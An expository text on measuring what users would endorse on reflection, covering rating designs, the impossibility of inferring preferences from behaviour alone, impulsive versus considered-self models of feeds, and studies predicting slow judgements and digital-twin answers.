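In a *crossed* design, people rate the same items under every combination of conditions. Suppose each user reviews the same six videos in each of four sessions, at least a week apart. They listen to cheerful music before two of the sessions and gloomy music before the other two. Xie and Li note that mood-induction methods like this are easy to use but that the mood can fade during a longer task. The sessions therefore need to be short, and users should report how they feel at the start and end of each one.

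In one session of each kind, the app asks "Was it worth your time?" In the other, it asks "Would you have been better off skipping it?" and reverses the scale afterwards. The reversed question exposes people who tend to agree with whatever they read. The app randomises the order of the four sessions so that drift over time isn't mistaken for an effect of mood or wording. Each session takes 18 minutes, at three minutes per rating.

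For one person, a rating of item $i$ in mood $k$ with wording $q$ is then

$$r_{ikq} = \mu + \theta_i + a_k + w_q + (\theta a)_{ik} + (\theta w)_{iq} + \varepsilon_{ikq}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the person's average rating and $\theta_i$ is how much they favour the item regardless of mood and wording. The terms $a_k$ and $w_q$ raise or lower every item together, so they don't affect the ranking. The terms in brackets do affect it, because they describe how a mood or a wording favours some items over others. The remaining term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, including anything peculiar to that day.

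Each pair in this invented table gives Dana's rating of the quarrels first and of the tap video second. The app has already reversed the scale where necessary.

| What drives the ratings | Cheerful, "worth your time" | Cheerful, "better off skipping" | Gloomy, "worth your time" | Gloomy, "better off skipping" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable preference | 2, 7 | 2, 6 | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Mood raises or lowers everything | 4, 7 | 4, 7 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
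| Mood changes the order | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Wording changes the order | 6, 4 | 2, 6 | 6, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Noise | 5, 3 | 2, 6 | 4, 5 | 6, 2 |

Two videos aren't enough to tell which row describes Dana, because noise will sometimes produce the same ratings as any of the other patterns. With several hundred users, the team can estimate how large each term usually is. Suppose the variance of $\theta$ is 2, the mood and wording terms that affect the ranking have variances of 0.2 and 0.3, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. Stable preference then accounts for 67% of the variance in a single rating. Averaging all four sessions halves the mood and wording variances and quarters the noise variance, raising the share to 84%.

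A stable reflective rating might still be just a less noisy version of the quick one. To check, the team needs quick ratings of the same videos on other days, given straight after a replay and without any reminders. The team can then correlate these with the reflective ratings and divide by the ceiling. If the result is close to 1, averaging several quick ratings would provide almost everything that reflection does. A result of 0.65, along with reflective ratings that agree across moods and wordings, would indicate that people have a considered view that differs from their reactions.

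The design can't detect an error that every session shares. If Dana has absorbed her colleagues' contempt for sketch comedy, she may give the sketch a 2 four times in a row, and her preference would look stable and reflective.

### Why imperfect ratings can still help

A flawed reflective rating can still be useful if its errors aren't strongly correlated with those in the behavioural data. Suppose a team has two estimates of how much Dana favours a video, one from her behaviour and one from her reflective rating, each with an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates halves the variance to 0.5. If the errors correlate at 0.8, perhaps because Dana judges each video by how long she watched it, averaging only reduces the variance to 0.9. Even a rating with an error variance of 2 helps if its errors are independent, since giving it a third of the weight reduces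 the combined variance to 0.67.

Random errors also matter less in training than in a single person's score, because a model learns from many people's answers and their random errors tend to cancel out. If each reflective rating of a certain kind of video is off by a random 1.5 points, the average from 400 people is typically off by less than 0.1. But if watch time consistently rates quarrels two points higher than people would on reflection, more viewings won't correct the error. People's tendency to give worthy-sounding answers also causes a consistent error, but if it raises the ratings of lectures by only half a point, reflective ratings are still the better guide to whether Dana wants more quarrels.

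Asking people to rate the same item again can reduce the random error in their ratings. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) had users re-rate items, used the new answers to clean the data, and reported large gains in recommendation accuracy. Re-rating everything is impractical, so they also tested re-rating only some items. A team collecting reflective ratings could spend most of its budget on new items and repeat a small share to measure the noise. It should not clean the ratings in its test set, because that could make a model look more accurate without improving it.

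## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person would endorse?

Reflective ratings take people's time and contain errors, while a platform collects its logs automatically. If analysing the logs could reveal what people would endorse, the ratings would be unnecessary. People often make this kind of inference about each other. A flatmate who saw Dana watching the quarrels near midnight, yawning and checking the clock, would guess that she wished she were in bed. But the guess relies on what the flatmate already believes about people and about what yawning and checking the clock usually mean, and a log doesn't contain those beliefs.

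### Any log fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts. The *reward function* $R$ says how much she wants each action in each situation. The *planner* $D$ turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, biases and lapses. Her *policy* $\pi$ is what she actually does in each situation, so

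$$\pi = D(R).$$

An observer sees a person's policy $\pi$ and wants to know their reward function $R$. By the theorem, for every $\pi$ and every $R$ there is a planner $D$ with $D(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $D$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

Suppose Dana always picks the quarrels over the pensions lecture. At least four explanations fit:

| What Dana wants | How she decides |
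|---|---|
| The quarrels | She picks what she wants most |
| The lecture | She picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She taps the quarrels by reflex |
| The lecture | She gives too much weight to the next few minutes |

Most people would dismiss the second explanation and take the first or the fourth seriously, but nothing in the log justifies that judgement. A longer log wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what Dana would do in every possible situation.

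This matters for systems that act on a person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about systems that can't rule out any reward function. Whatever such a system does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't rule out the Dana who picks what she wants least, even though she sounds contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

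Any planner and reward function that explain Dana's behaviour must together contain a description of it, because running the planner on the reward function outputs $\pi$. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than $\pi$. "She wants nothing and does $\pi$" adds only a few symbols to $\pi$, so it is about as short as an explanation can get. Simplicity doesn't rule out the contrived Dana either. We can reverse both the wants and the planner in any explanation by adding little more than two minus signs, so a Dana who hates quarrels and chooses perversely is about as simple as one who loves them and chooses well.

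Sensible explanations are probably longer, because they have to say how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would need to say why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove. The rest of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since the sensible explanation could be a single character in a language invented for that purpose.

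The observer therefore needs what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as deciding well. The observer can't get these from observation. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who looks confident. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. Both explanations fit the same call, but their reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who read Alice's reasoning could tell which was right, but only if they knew what each step meant.

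The theorem still applies if we ask Dana, since answering a question is also behaviour. Her answer helps only if we assume she is more or less sincere. Few people would object to that assumption, but others are easier to doubt. To see what each assumption contributes, we can suppose that Dana has a settled view to recover, although economists and philosophers dispute whether people do.

### An impulsive self and a considered self

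*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The guest who emptied it may have been hoping that the host would take it away. The platform in the paper's model has no profit motive and aims to make users better off, but it can only see how long they stay.

A user goes through a feed one item at a time. Her impulsive self reacts to the item in front of her, and her considered self weighs its value against other uses of the time. Four numbers describe her:

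- $v$, the average value of an item to her considered self while she still wants more
- $W$, the value of what she could otherwise do in the time an item takes
- $q$, the chance after each item that she still wants more
- $p$, the chance that an item pulls her straight on to the next one, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness"

Her session has two phases. In the first, she still wants more and gains $v - W$ on average from each item. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. In the second, she has had enough. Further items give her nothing and still cost her $W$ each, but she can leave only when an item fails to pull her on. She watches $p/(1-p)$ of these unwanted items on average. Her expected session length $T$ and welfare $S$ are therefore

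$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Her considered self also decides whether to open the app. It knows how her sessions tend to go and stays away if $\mathbb{E}[S]$ would be negative.

Write $A = 1/(1-q)$ for the average number of items she wants. The second equation then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = vA - W\,\mathbb{E}[T],$$

which is the value of the wanted items minus the cost of all the time. As long as she keeps visiting, a change that lengthens her sessions makes her worse off exactly when

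$$\Delta(vA) < W\,\Delta\mathbb{E}[T],$$

where $\Delta$ means the change in a quantity. In words, the extra value is less than the extra time would have been worth elsewhere.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish, or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen without an impulsive self, as when a user watches a long series on dripping taps although one good clip would have been enough. With $p = 0$ and $W = 1$, a feed with $v = 6$ and $A = 2$ gives welfare of 10 in two items, while one with $v = 2$ and $A = 8$ gives only 8 in eight items.

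Moreish content may also be more valuable to the considered self, in which case engagement and welfare can rise together up to a point. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. Session lengths alone don't show whether a platform's content meets these conditions.

### Two users with the same log

Dana and another invented user, Omar, use the same feed of short clips. Let $W = 1$ for both.

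| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item pulls her or him on, $p$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of still wanting more, $q$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value of a wanted item, $v$ | 6 | 2 |
| Wanted items per session, on average | 2 | 10 |
| Unwanted items per session, on average | 9 | 1 |
| Session length, on average | 11 | 11 |
| Welfare per session, on average | 1 | 9 |

Their sessions match in more than average length. The chance that a session lasts exactly $t$ items is

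$$P(T=t) = (1-p)(1-q)\sum_{k=1}^{t} q^{\,k-1}p^{\,t-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of wanted items. Swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change this sum, and Dana's numbers are Omar's swapped. However many of their session lengths the platform records, it can't tell the two apart.

Dana and Omar both watched the same 20 clips last night. In sessions of that length, someone like Dana wants about 2.25 of the clips on average, and someone like Omar wants about 18.75. Dana's expected welfare is $6 \times 2.25 - 20 = -6.5$, and Omar's is $2 \times 18.75 - 20 = 17.5$. A week later, after the same careful review, Dana rates the evening 2 and Omar rates it 6.

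Dana keeps opening the app because her shorter sessions make up for evenings like this one, but she is close to giving up. If the platform makes its clips slightly more moreish, so that her $p$ rises from 0.9 to about 0.909, her average session lengthens from 11 items to 12 and her average welfare falls to zero. If $p$ rises any further, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why heavy users sometimes go "cold turkey". A team that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until she quit.

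### What one survey answer adds

Suppose the team asks Dana how many of last night's 20 clips she wanted to watch, and she says two. Session lengths have shown that one of her two chances is 0.9 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. If she counts accurately, an answer of two is about 22,000 times as likely from someone with Dana's numbers as from someone with Omar's. People count badly and may be embarrassed, so the true ratio would be much smaller, but even a rough answer would distinguish Dana from Omar.

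The answer still doesn't show whether the evening was worth her time. It was worth it if each of the two clips was worth more than ten times what she could otherwise have done in the time one clip takes. To find out, the team has to ask her directly whether it was worth it.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose using such ratings to see whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length. In this example, a session of five clips has an expected welfare of 6.8 for Dana and 3.1 for Omar. At 20 clips, Dana's figure drops to −6.5 and Omar's rises to 17.5. Ratings of a few short and long sessions would therefore reveal the difference. A team that surveyed people only after short sessions would conclude that the feed suited Dana better.

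### What a record of return visits adds

Return visits offer a way to do without the survey. Suppose the value of Dana's and Omar's other options varies from day to day, anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 with equal probability. Each of them opens the app when a session is worth at least as much as the time it takes, which means when

$$W \le \frac{vA}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

The right-hand side is $12/11$ (about 1.09) for Dana and $20/11$ (about 1.82) for Omar, so Dana opens the app on about 59% of days and Omar opens it every day. Their sessions are as similar as before.

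The team can work backwards from her 59% to the threshold of 1.09. Her average welfare on a day when $W = 1$ is then $(1.09 - 1) \times 11$, or about 1, which is correct. Omar never stays away, so the team learns only that his threshold is at least 1.5 and his average welfare at least 5.5.

To make this calculation, the team must know what else each person could be doing. Someone exactly like Omar but with better options elsewhere, ranging from 1.23 to 2.23, would also visit on 59% of days, and the team would mistake him for someone like Dana. Following the same people over time reduces the problem, because most people's alternatives vary less from month to month than they do from person to person. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a comparison of this kind. If a change to the feed lengthens sessions while people visit less often, it has probably made the feed more moreish.

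### Does coming back show value?

In the two-self model, the decision to open the app belongs entirely to the considered self. In practice, people also open apps on impulse. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow for this by assuming that an impulsive pull fades faster than the memory of something worthwhile. In their model, each past visit temporarily raises the rate at which a user returns:

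$$\text{rate}(t) = \mu + \sum_{s<t}\Big(a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1(t-s)} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2(t-s)}\Big), \qquad b_2 < b_1.$$

Here $\mu$ is a background rate and the sum runs over past visits at times $s$. On average, a session triggers $a_1$ extra visits through impulse and $a_2$ through value, and both numbers depend on what the user saw in that session. The impulse effect fades at rate $b_1$ and the value effect at rate $b_2$.

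Suppose impulse and value each trigger 0.4 extra visits, with $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = 0.1$ per day. An hour after a session, impulse adds 0.74 visits per day and value adds 0.04. After a week, impulse adds almost nothing, while value still adds 0.02. Returns within the hour therefore mostly reflect impulse, and returns after a week mostly reflect value.

Agarwal and colleagues at Meta prove that, under certain conditions, enough data of this form can separate the two effects. In simulations, recommendations based on the slow component served users much better than recommendations optimised for engagement. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so these tests can't show that real people do.

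The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow effect value is a further assumption. Habit is the obvious counterexample. Suppose Dana has opened the app in bed every night for a year and wishes she didn't. Because her returns are steady and long-lasting, the model would attribute them to value and recommend more of whatever she watches in bed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction.

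*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who form habits. Each simulated user chooses partly by planning and partly by habit, which means repeating choices that were rewarded before. When most content was highly addictive for the users and the recommender maximised engagement, most users settled into choosing short-term rewards too often. They kept coming back even though this reduced their long-term reward. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens among real people.

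People may also value something and not return for more. The tap video was so useful that Dana has no reason to look for another. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines during extended use. A keen user may then come back less often for a while, even though the content is as good as ever.

A team could test for habit by turning off the evening notification for a random half of users and seeing whose visits fall. A drop isn't conclusive either, since people sometimes need reminding of things they value.

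### Modelling the flaw

Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people usually choose what is best for them and slip at random. Lyngs and colleagues give the example of a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. Random slips would cancel out over time, but the smoker's slips always lead to smoking, so inferring from them with such a method gives the result that the smoker wants to smoke.

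Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built specific flaws into their model of how people make decisions. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this method uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and time-inconsistent discounting.

The sketch and the lecture from the earlier example of present bias show how this can work. The sketch had an immediate pleasure of 5 and a later benefit of 1, while the lecture had 1 and 6. Suppose Dana picks the sketch for tonight but the lecture for tomorrow. A model with random slips has to treat one of these choices as a mistake and can't say which. A model with present bias explains both. She values the lecture more overall, but shrinks later benefits by a factor $\beta$. Choosing the sketch tonight requires

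$$5 + \beta > 1 + 6\beta, \quad\text{so}\quad \beta < 0.8.$$

The team has learned something about her bias, and it has a reason to trust the choice she made for tomorrow.

Now suppose that Dana has a headache tonight and expects to be well tomorrow. She would pick the same two items even without present bias, because the pensions lecture is no use to her while her head hurts. On reflection, she would endorse both choices. The model would still infer that $\beta$ is below 0.8, and a recommender that corrected for her supposed bias would offer her the lecture tonight anyway. If the log recorded headaches, the team could allow for them, but it can't list everything that makes tonight different from tomorrow.

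This example also gave the values in advance. A real team would have to estimate the pleasures, the benefits and $\beta$ together, and many combinations would fit the same behaviour. Adding a second possible flaw, such as habit, would allow even more.

### Are slower choices more considered?

A team can also compare a quick choice with a slower one and treat the slower one as closer to what the person would endorse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest doing this inside the feed by offering breaks, which give the considered self a chance to take over. If people often leave as soon as a break appears, the content before it was probably moreish. Autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, should have the opposite effect. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

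But interruptions also drive away people who were enjoying themselves. A cinema that stopped the film every ten minutes would lose some of its audience, but that wouldn't show that they had been watching against their better judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these inferences depend on the designer's intuition about what a feature does, which can't be derived from the data.

The time a person takes to choose is an even less reliable guide to what they would endorse. In *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, Wang and Zaman (2016) timed 42 students and 164 online workers as they chose between pairs of items such as films and mathematicians. The students took about two seconds to choose between Carl Gauss and the less famous Guillaume de l'Hôpital, and 89% chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and were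 much more evenly split. The extra time suggests that the choice was close, which doesn't mean the students thought about it more deeply.

Some quick answers were careless. The online workers, who had no supervisor, answered in 2.11 seconds on average, compared with 3.18 for the students, and their choices were closer to random. Wang and Zaman's model uses both choices and response times to correct for inattention. It wouldn't detect the problem with Dana's choices, because she taps the quarrels quickly and consistently, which in these data indicates a strong preference.

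Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, compare choosing an item with rating it afterwards. They assume that both depend on the item's lasting value $u$ and its immediate appeal $a$, and that ratings give more weight to value:

$$\text{choice} = \lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)a, \qquad \text{rating} = \lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)a, \qquad \lambda_F > \lambda_C.$$

If the weights are known, these are two equations with two unknowns, and

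$$u = \frac{(1-\lambda_C)\,\text{rating} - (1-\lambda_F)\,\text{choice}}{\lambda_F - \lambda_C}.$$

Suppose the quarrels score 5 on choice and 3 on rating. If lasting value has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, which is typical of the paper's simulated users, the quarrels have a lasting value of 2 and an appeal of 6. If ratings reflect value alone ($\lambda_F = 1$), the lasting value is 3. If ratings are only half about value, it is −1. All three versions fit Dana's choice and rating perfectly, but the quarrels do her good in the first two and not in the third. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights from many users at once, using further assumptions about how tastes vary and what people do when they leave the platform.

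The order of the weights is open to doubt. It is plausible for a rating that Dana gives after some thought, but she gave the quarrels a 6 on her way out, while her pulse was still up. Appeal may have influenced that rating as much as it influenced her choice. The two scores would then measure nearly the same thing, and the formula would divide by a number close to zero, so small errors in either score would produce large errors in the estimate of $u$.

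One of the paper's anecdotes shows that even a slow choice can be a poor guide to what a person would endorse. An author's first Netflix DVD was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs almost four hours, and the author returned it unwatched after four months. The order might have expressed a considered wish to see the film, or a wish to be someone who watches such films. The author eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, which suggests that the months of not watching reflected the alternatives at home more than a dislike of the film. But a plane offers little else to do, so the flight doesn't show how much the author wanted to see it either.

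Anwar and colleagues tested their method on ratings from the film site MovieLens. The site's data don't record which films users saw recommended and passed over, so the researchers simulated the missing choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected lasting value alone. In the simulation, their recommender gave users more value than recommenders based on ratings or on clicks. The result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Checking those assumptions would require collecting choices, quick ratings and reflective ratings of the same items from the same people.

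## Can models predict slow judgements from quick ones?

Few datasets contain both a quick and a careful judgement of the same thing by the same person. Film sites keep ratings and conferences keep reviewers' scores, but neither records what the same people thought after thirty seconds. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected such pairs for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, which appears to be the first direct attempt to predict the slow answer from the quick one.

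### Quick and slow answers about facts

Evans and colleagues set two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the political task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability.

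People answered each question three times. In the estimation task, they had 15 seconds for a quick answer, then up to 60 more to change it, then up to 180 more. In the political task, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A slow judgement could therefore follow about four minutes of thought on an estimation question or eight minutes of research on a political statement, although people could stop sooner. The project gathered 18,577 judgements on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgements on 1,769 political statements, from more than 800 people.

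Write $h(q,u,t)$ for the probability that user $u$ gives for question $q$ at time $t$, where $t$ is 0 for quick, 1 for medium and 2 for slow. A model produces a prediction $\hat h(q,u,2)$ for each pair in a test set $T$, and its score is the mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\big(h(q,u,2)-\hat h(q,u,2)\big)^2.$$

If someone ends at 0.9 and the model predicted 0.6, the squared error is 0.09. Evans and colleagues also removed slow answers from the training data to imitate a platform with many quick answers and few slow ones. In the most extreme version, only about 3% of the slow answers remained.

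Most of the models used *collaborative filtering*, a standard technique for recommending films, which predicts a person's answers from those of people who have answered similarly. Evans and colleagues adapted it by treating each person as three users, one for each of the three times. One version looked for the most similar users. Another, matrix factorisation, described each user and each question by a short list of learned numbers. Two more versions used neural networks. A Bayesian regression instead pooled everyone's answers to a question, ignoring who gave them, and fitted a straight line to how the answers changed with time.

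Two comparison models had access to the right answers. One predicted that everyone would give the right answer with complete confidence. For each true statement, the other predicted the average probability that people gave to true statements, and it did the same for false ones. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, 3% of slow answers | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, 3% of slow answers |
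|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar users | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Knows the truth, predicts certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Knows the truth, predicts the average | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always predicts 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

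Compared with always predicting 50%, the best method reduced error by 29% on the estimation questions but only 10% on the political statements. Matrix factorisation did almost as well when 97% of the slow answers were hidden, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few reflective ratings. But the table doesn't include a model trained on only the remaining 3% of slow answers, so we can't tell from it how much the quick answers helped.

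### Why the dataset disappointed

Evans and colleagues say their dataset has serious limitations and is unlikely to be a good testing ground. In their slides for the project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues joke that it shows how to spend a million dollars "and get no conference paper out of it".

The quick and slow answers were too similar. Extra time made people more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They advise choosing tasks that need more thought, where each extra minute improves the answer a little, because people won't do extra work that seems unlikely to help.

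Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, and the best two-thirds may not have differed in skill. That helps explain why the Bayesian regression, which doesn't use participants' identities, did as well as any other method. Evans and colleagues recommend collecting many more answers per person and starting with practice questions. They also suggest asking for more informative answers, such as a written review. Most of their participants' slow answers to true statements fell between 60% and 100%, which left little variation for a model to predict.

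Finally, the models couldn't learn from the text of the questions which ones people would find hard, because each task had fewer than 2,500 questions. The researchers tried language models, but these overfitted, learning quirks of the small dataset instead of general patterns. The researchers suggest collecting far more questions, mostly with quick answers, or choosing a subject that existing language models already handle well. They also suggest recording the steps people take while deliberating, such as their web searches.

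### Facts and preferences

Questions with a right answer are easier to study than questions of preference, because careful thought tends to move people towards the same answer. Many quick answers in this dataset were 50%, and with more time people became more confident one way or the other. A model with access to the right answers can make a good guess about which way. On the political statements, the model that had this access and predicted the average did better than every model without it. Even complete information about the quarrel compilation wouldn't be enough for a model to predict where Dana will end up, since she and Omar could both think hard about it and end up disagreeing more.

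When a question has a true answer, researchers can also check whether slow answers are better than quick ones by comparing both with the truth. Dana's rating has no such standard, so if she lowers it from 6 to 2, they must look at how she reached the 2.

The research organisation Ought, which ran the project with Oxford University, explains on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that to predict what someone will think of a new machine-learning paper, a model has to understand both the paper and the reader, who may prefer detailed proofs or explanations in words. Evans and colleagues started a preference task like this, in which researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work. Too few volunteers took part for the results to be analysed, but they still recommend trying a version of the task, which would be much closer to Dana's case than questions about blue whales are.

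### The baseline to beat

A model could predict three different things about reflective ratings, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others. Suppose four users rate the quarrels quickly and then again after reflection. All the numbers are invented.

| | Quick rating | Reflective rating | Prediction: same as quick | Prediction: group average | Prediction: quick minus 1 |
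|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Omar | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Priya | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Tom | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | | | 4 | 4.25 | 3 |

A model that predicts 3.5 for everyone gets the average right but doesn't distinguish between individuals. A model that predicts a much higher answer for Omar than for Tom can predict individuals' ordinary answers. To predict the effect of reflection, a model has to identify Dana as the one who will change her mind.

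The simplest baseline for any such model is to use the person's quick answer, unchanged, as the prediction of their reflective one. This requires no data beyond the quick rating, and in this example its correlation with the reflective ratings is 0.65. A model that also achieves a correlation of 0.65 may therefore have learned nothing about reflection.

Write $d = r - m$ for the change from the quick rating to the reflective one. The error of the carried-forward answer splits into two parts:

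$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[d]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d).$$

Here, that is $4 = 1 + 3$. Ratings fall by 1 on average, so subtracting 1 from everyone's rating removes the first part, but it makes the predictions for Omar, Priya and Tom worse. To reduce the second part, a model has to distinguish people whose ratings will change from people whose ratings won't.

A slightly harder version of this baseline is a straight line fitted to the four pairs. People who give extreme ratings often give milder ones the next time, simply because their answers are noisy. The fitted line accounts for this by pulling high and low ratings towards the middle, which cuts the error to about 2.5. A model should beat that line too before anyone credits it with understanding reflection.

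Which prediction does better also depends on the error measure. Mean absolute error counts a miss of 4 as only four times as bad as a miss of 1. By this measure, carrying the quick answer forward has an error of 1, while subtracting 1 from everyone's quick answer has an error of 1.5. Predicting no change tends to do better on mean absolute error when most people keep their answers.

Evans and colleagues don't report how well a person's quick answer, carried forward unchanged, predicts their slow judgement. They also removed the person's own quick answer in 80% of test cases, so their models' scores mostly show how well other people's answers and the person's answers to other questions predict a slow judgement. The data are public and contain both quick and slow answers, so anyone could calculate the missing baseline.

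### Predicting an individual's ordinary answers

Language models have since removed one of the obstacles, because they can read a question or a long interview without first training on thousands of similar ones. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*), Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested what models can do with such interviews. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later.

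A language model received information about one participant and answered as that person, without seeing the answer it had to predict. The table gives the results for 150 survey questions.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Language model given demographic details | 60.4 |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4 |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
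| Open model given the same, and trained on other participants' answers to the target questions | 75.2 |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5 |

Researchers in this area often divide a model's accuracy by people's agreement with themselves. The model with both interview and survey scores 92% by that measure, but always giving the most common answer would score 75%. It is more informative to compare the model's accuracy with both of these reference points. Always giving the most common answer is 59.3% accurate, and people agree with themselves 79.5% of the time. The model is 72.8% accurate, about two-thirds of the way from the first figure to the second, which is good evidence that it can predict individuals' ordinary answers.

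A model can also predict people's answers more accurately than people agree with themselves. If someone answers yes nine times out of ten, at random, two of their answers to the same question will match 82% of the time, while a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

The bottom row is a carried-forward baseline. Copying a person's first answer would predict their second correctly 79.5% of the time, which is higher than any of the models' accuracy in predicting the first. People gave their second answers after a delay but without any procedure for reflection, so changes from the first would mainly be noise and ordinary drift.

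The interview and survey didn't help the model predict everything. In the economic games, its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

Other teams have built *digital twins*, language models that answer as a particular person using a record of that person's past answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the best-known public dataset, Twin-2K-500, which contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again.

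In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average error by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If Dana answers 2 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 6, the error is 4 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 0.33.

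| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the person's record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Using more than 500 answers per person improved accuracy by a negligible 0.002 over demographic details alone. It raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still weak. Peng and colleagues calculate this correlation across people for each question, whereas the much higher figures in some earlier work come from correlating across questions for each person. The second method overstates how well a model distinguishes between people. If nearly everyone likes comedy and dislikes adverts, a model that predicts those answers for everyone will match each person's pattern of answers fairly well, but it won't predict whether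 Dana likes comedy more than Omar does.

The two projects tested their models on different tasks. Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey attitudes from interviews and other survey answers. They estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about 10% of the questions and gave a basis for inferring it for another 40%. Peng and colleagues used new studies on subjects that the old answers often barely covered. Park and colleagues' current figures also come from a newer language model. Together, the results suggest that personal data help when they are closely related to the question. A few of Dana's reflective ratings of similar videos would probably help her app more than her answers to a long personality test.

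### Predicting a change of mind

None of those studies measures how a person's answer changes after reflection. The nearest evidence comes from *deliberative polls*, in which researchers survey a group about public policy, give it balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey it again. This procedure involves reflection, but not on personal choices such as how to spend an evening.

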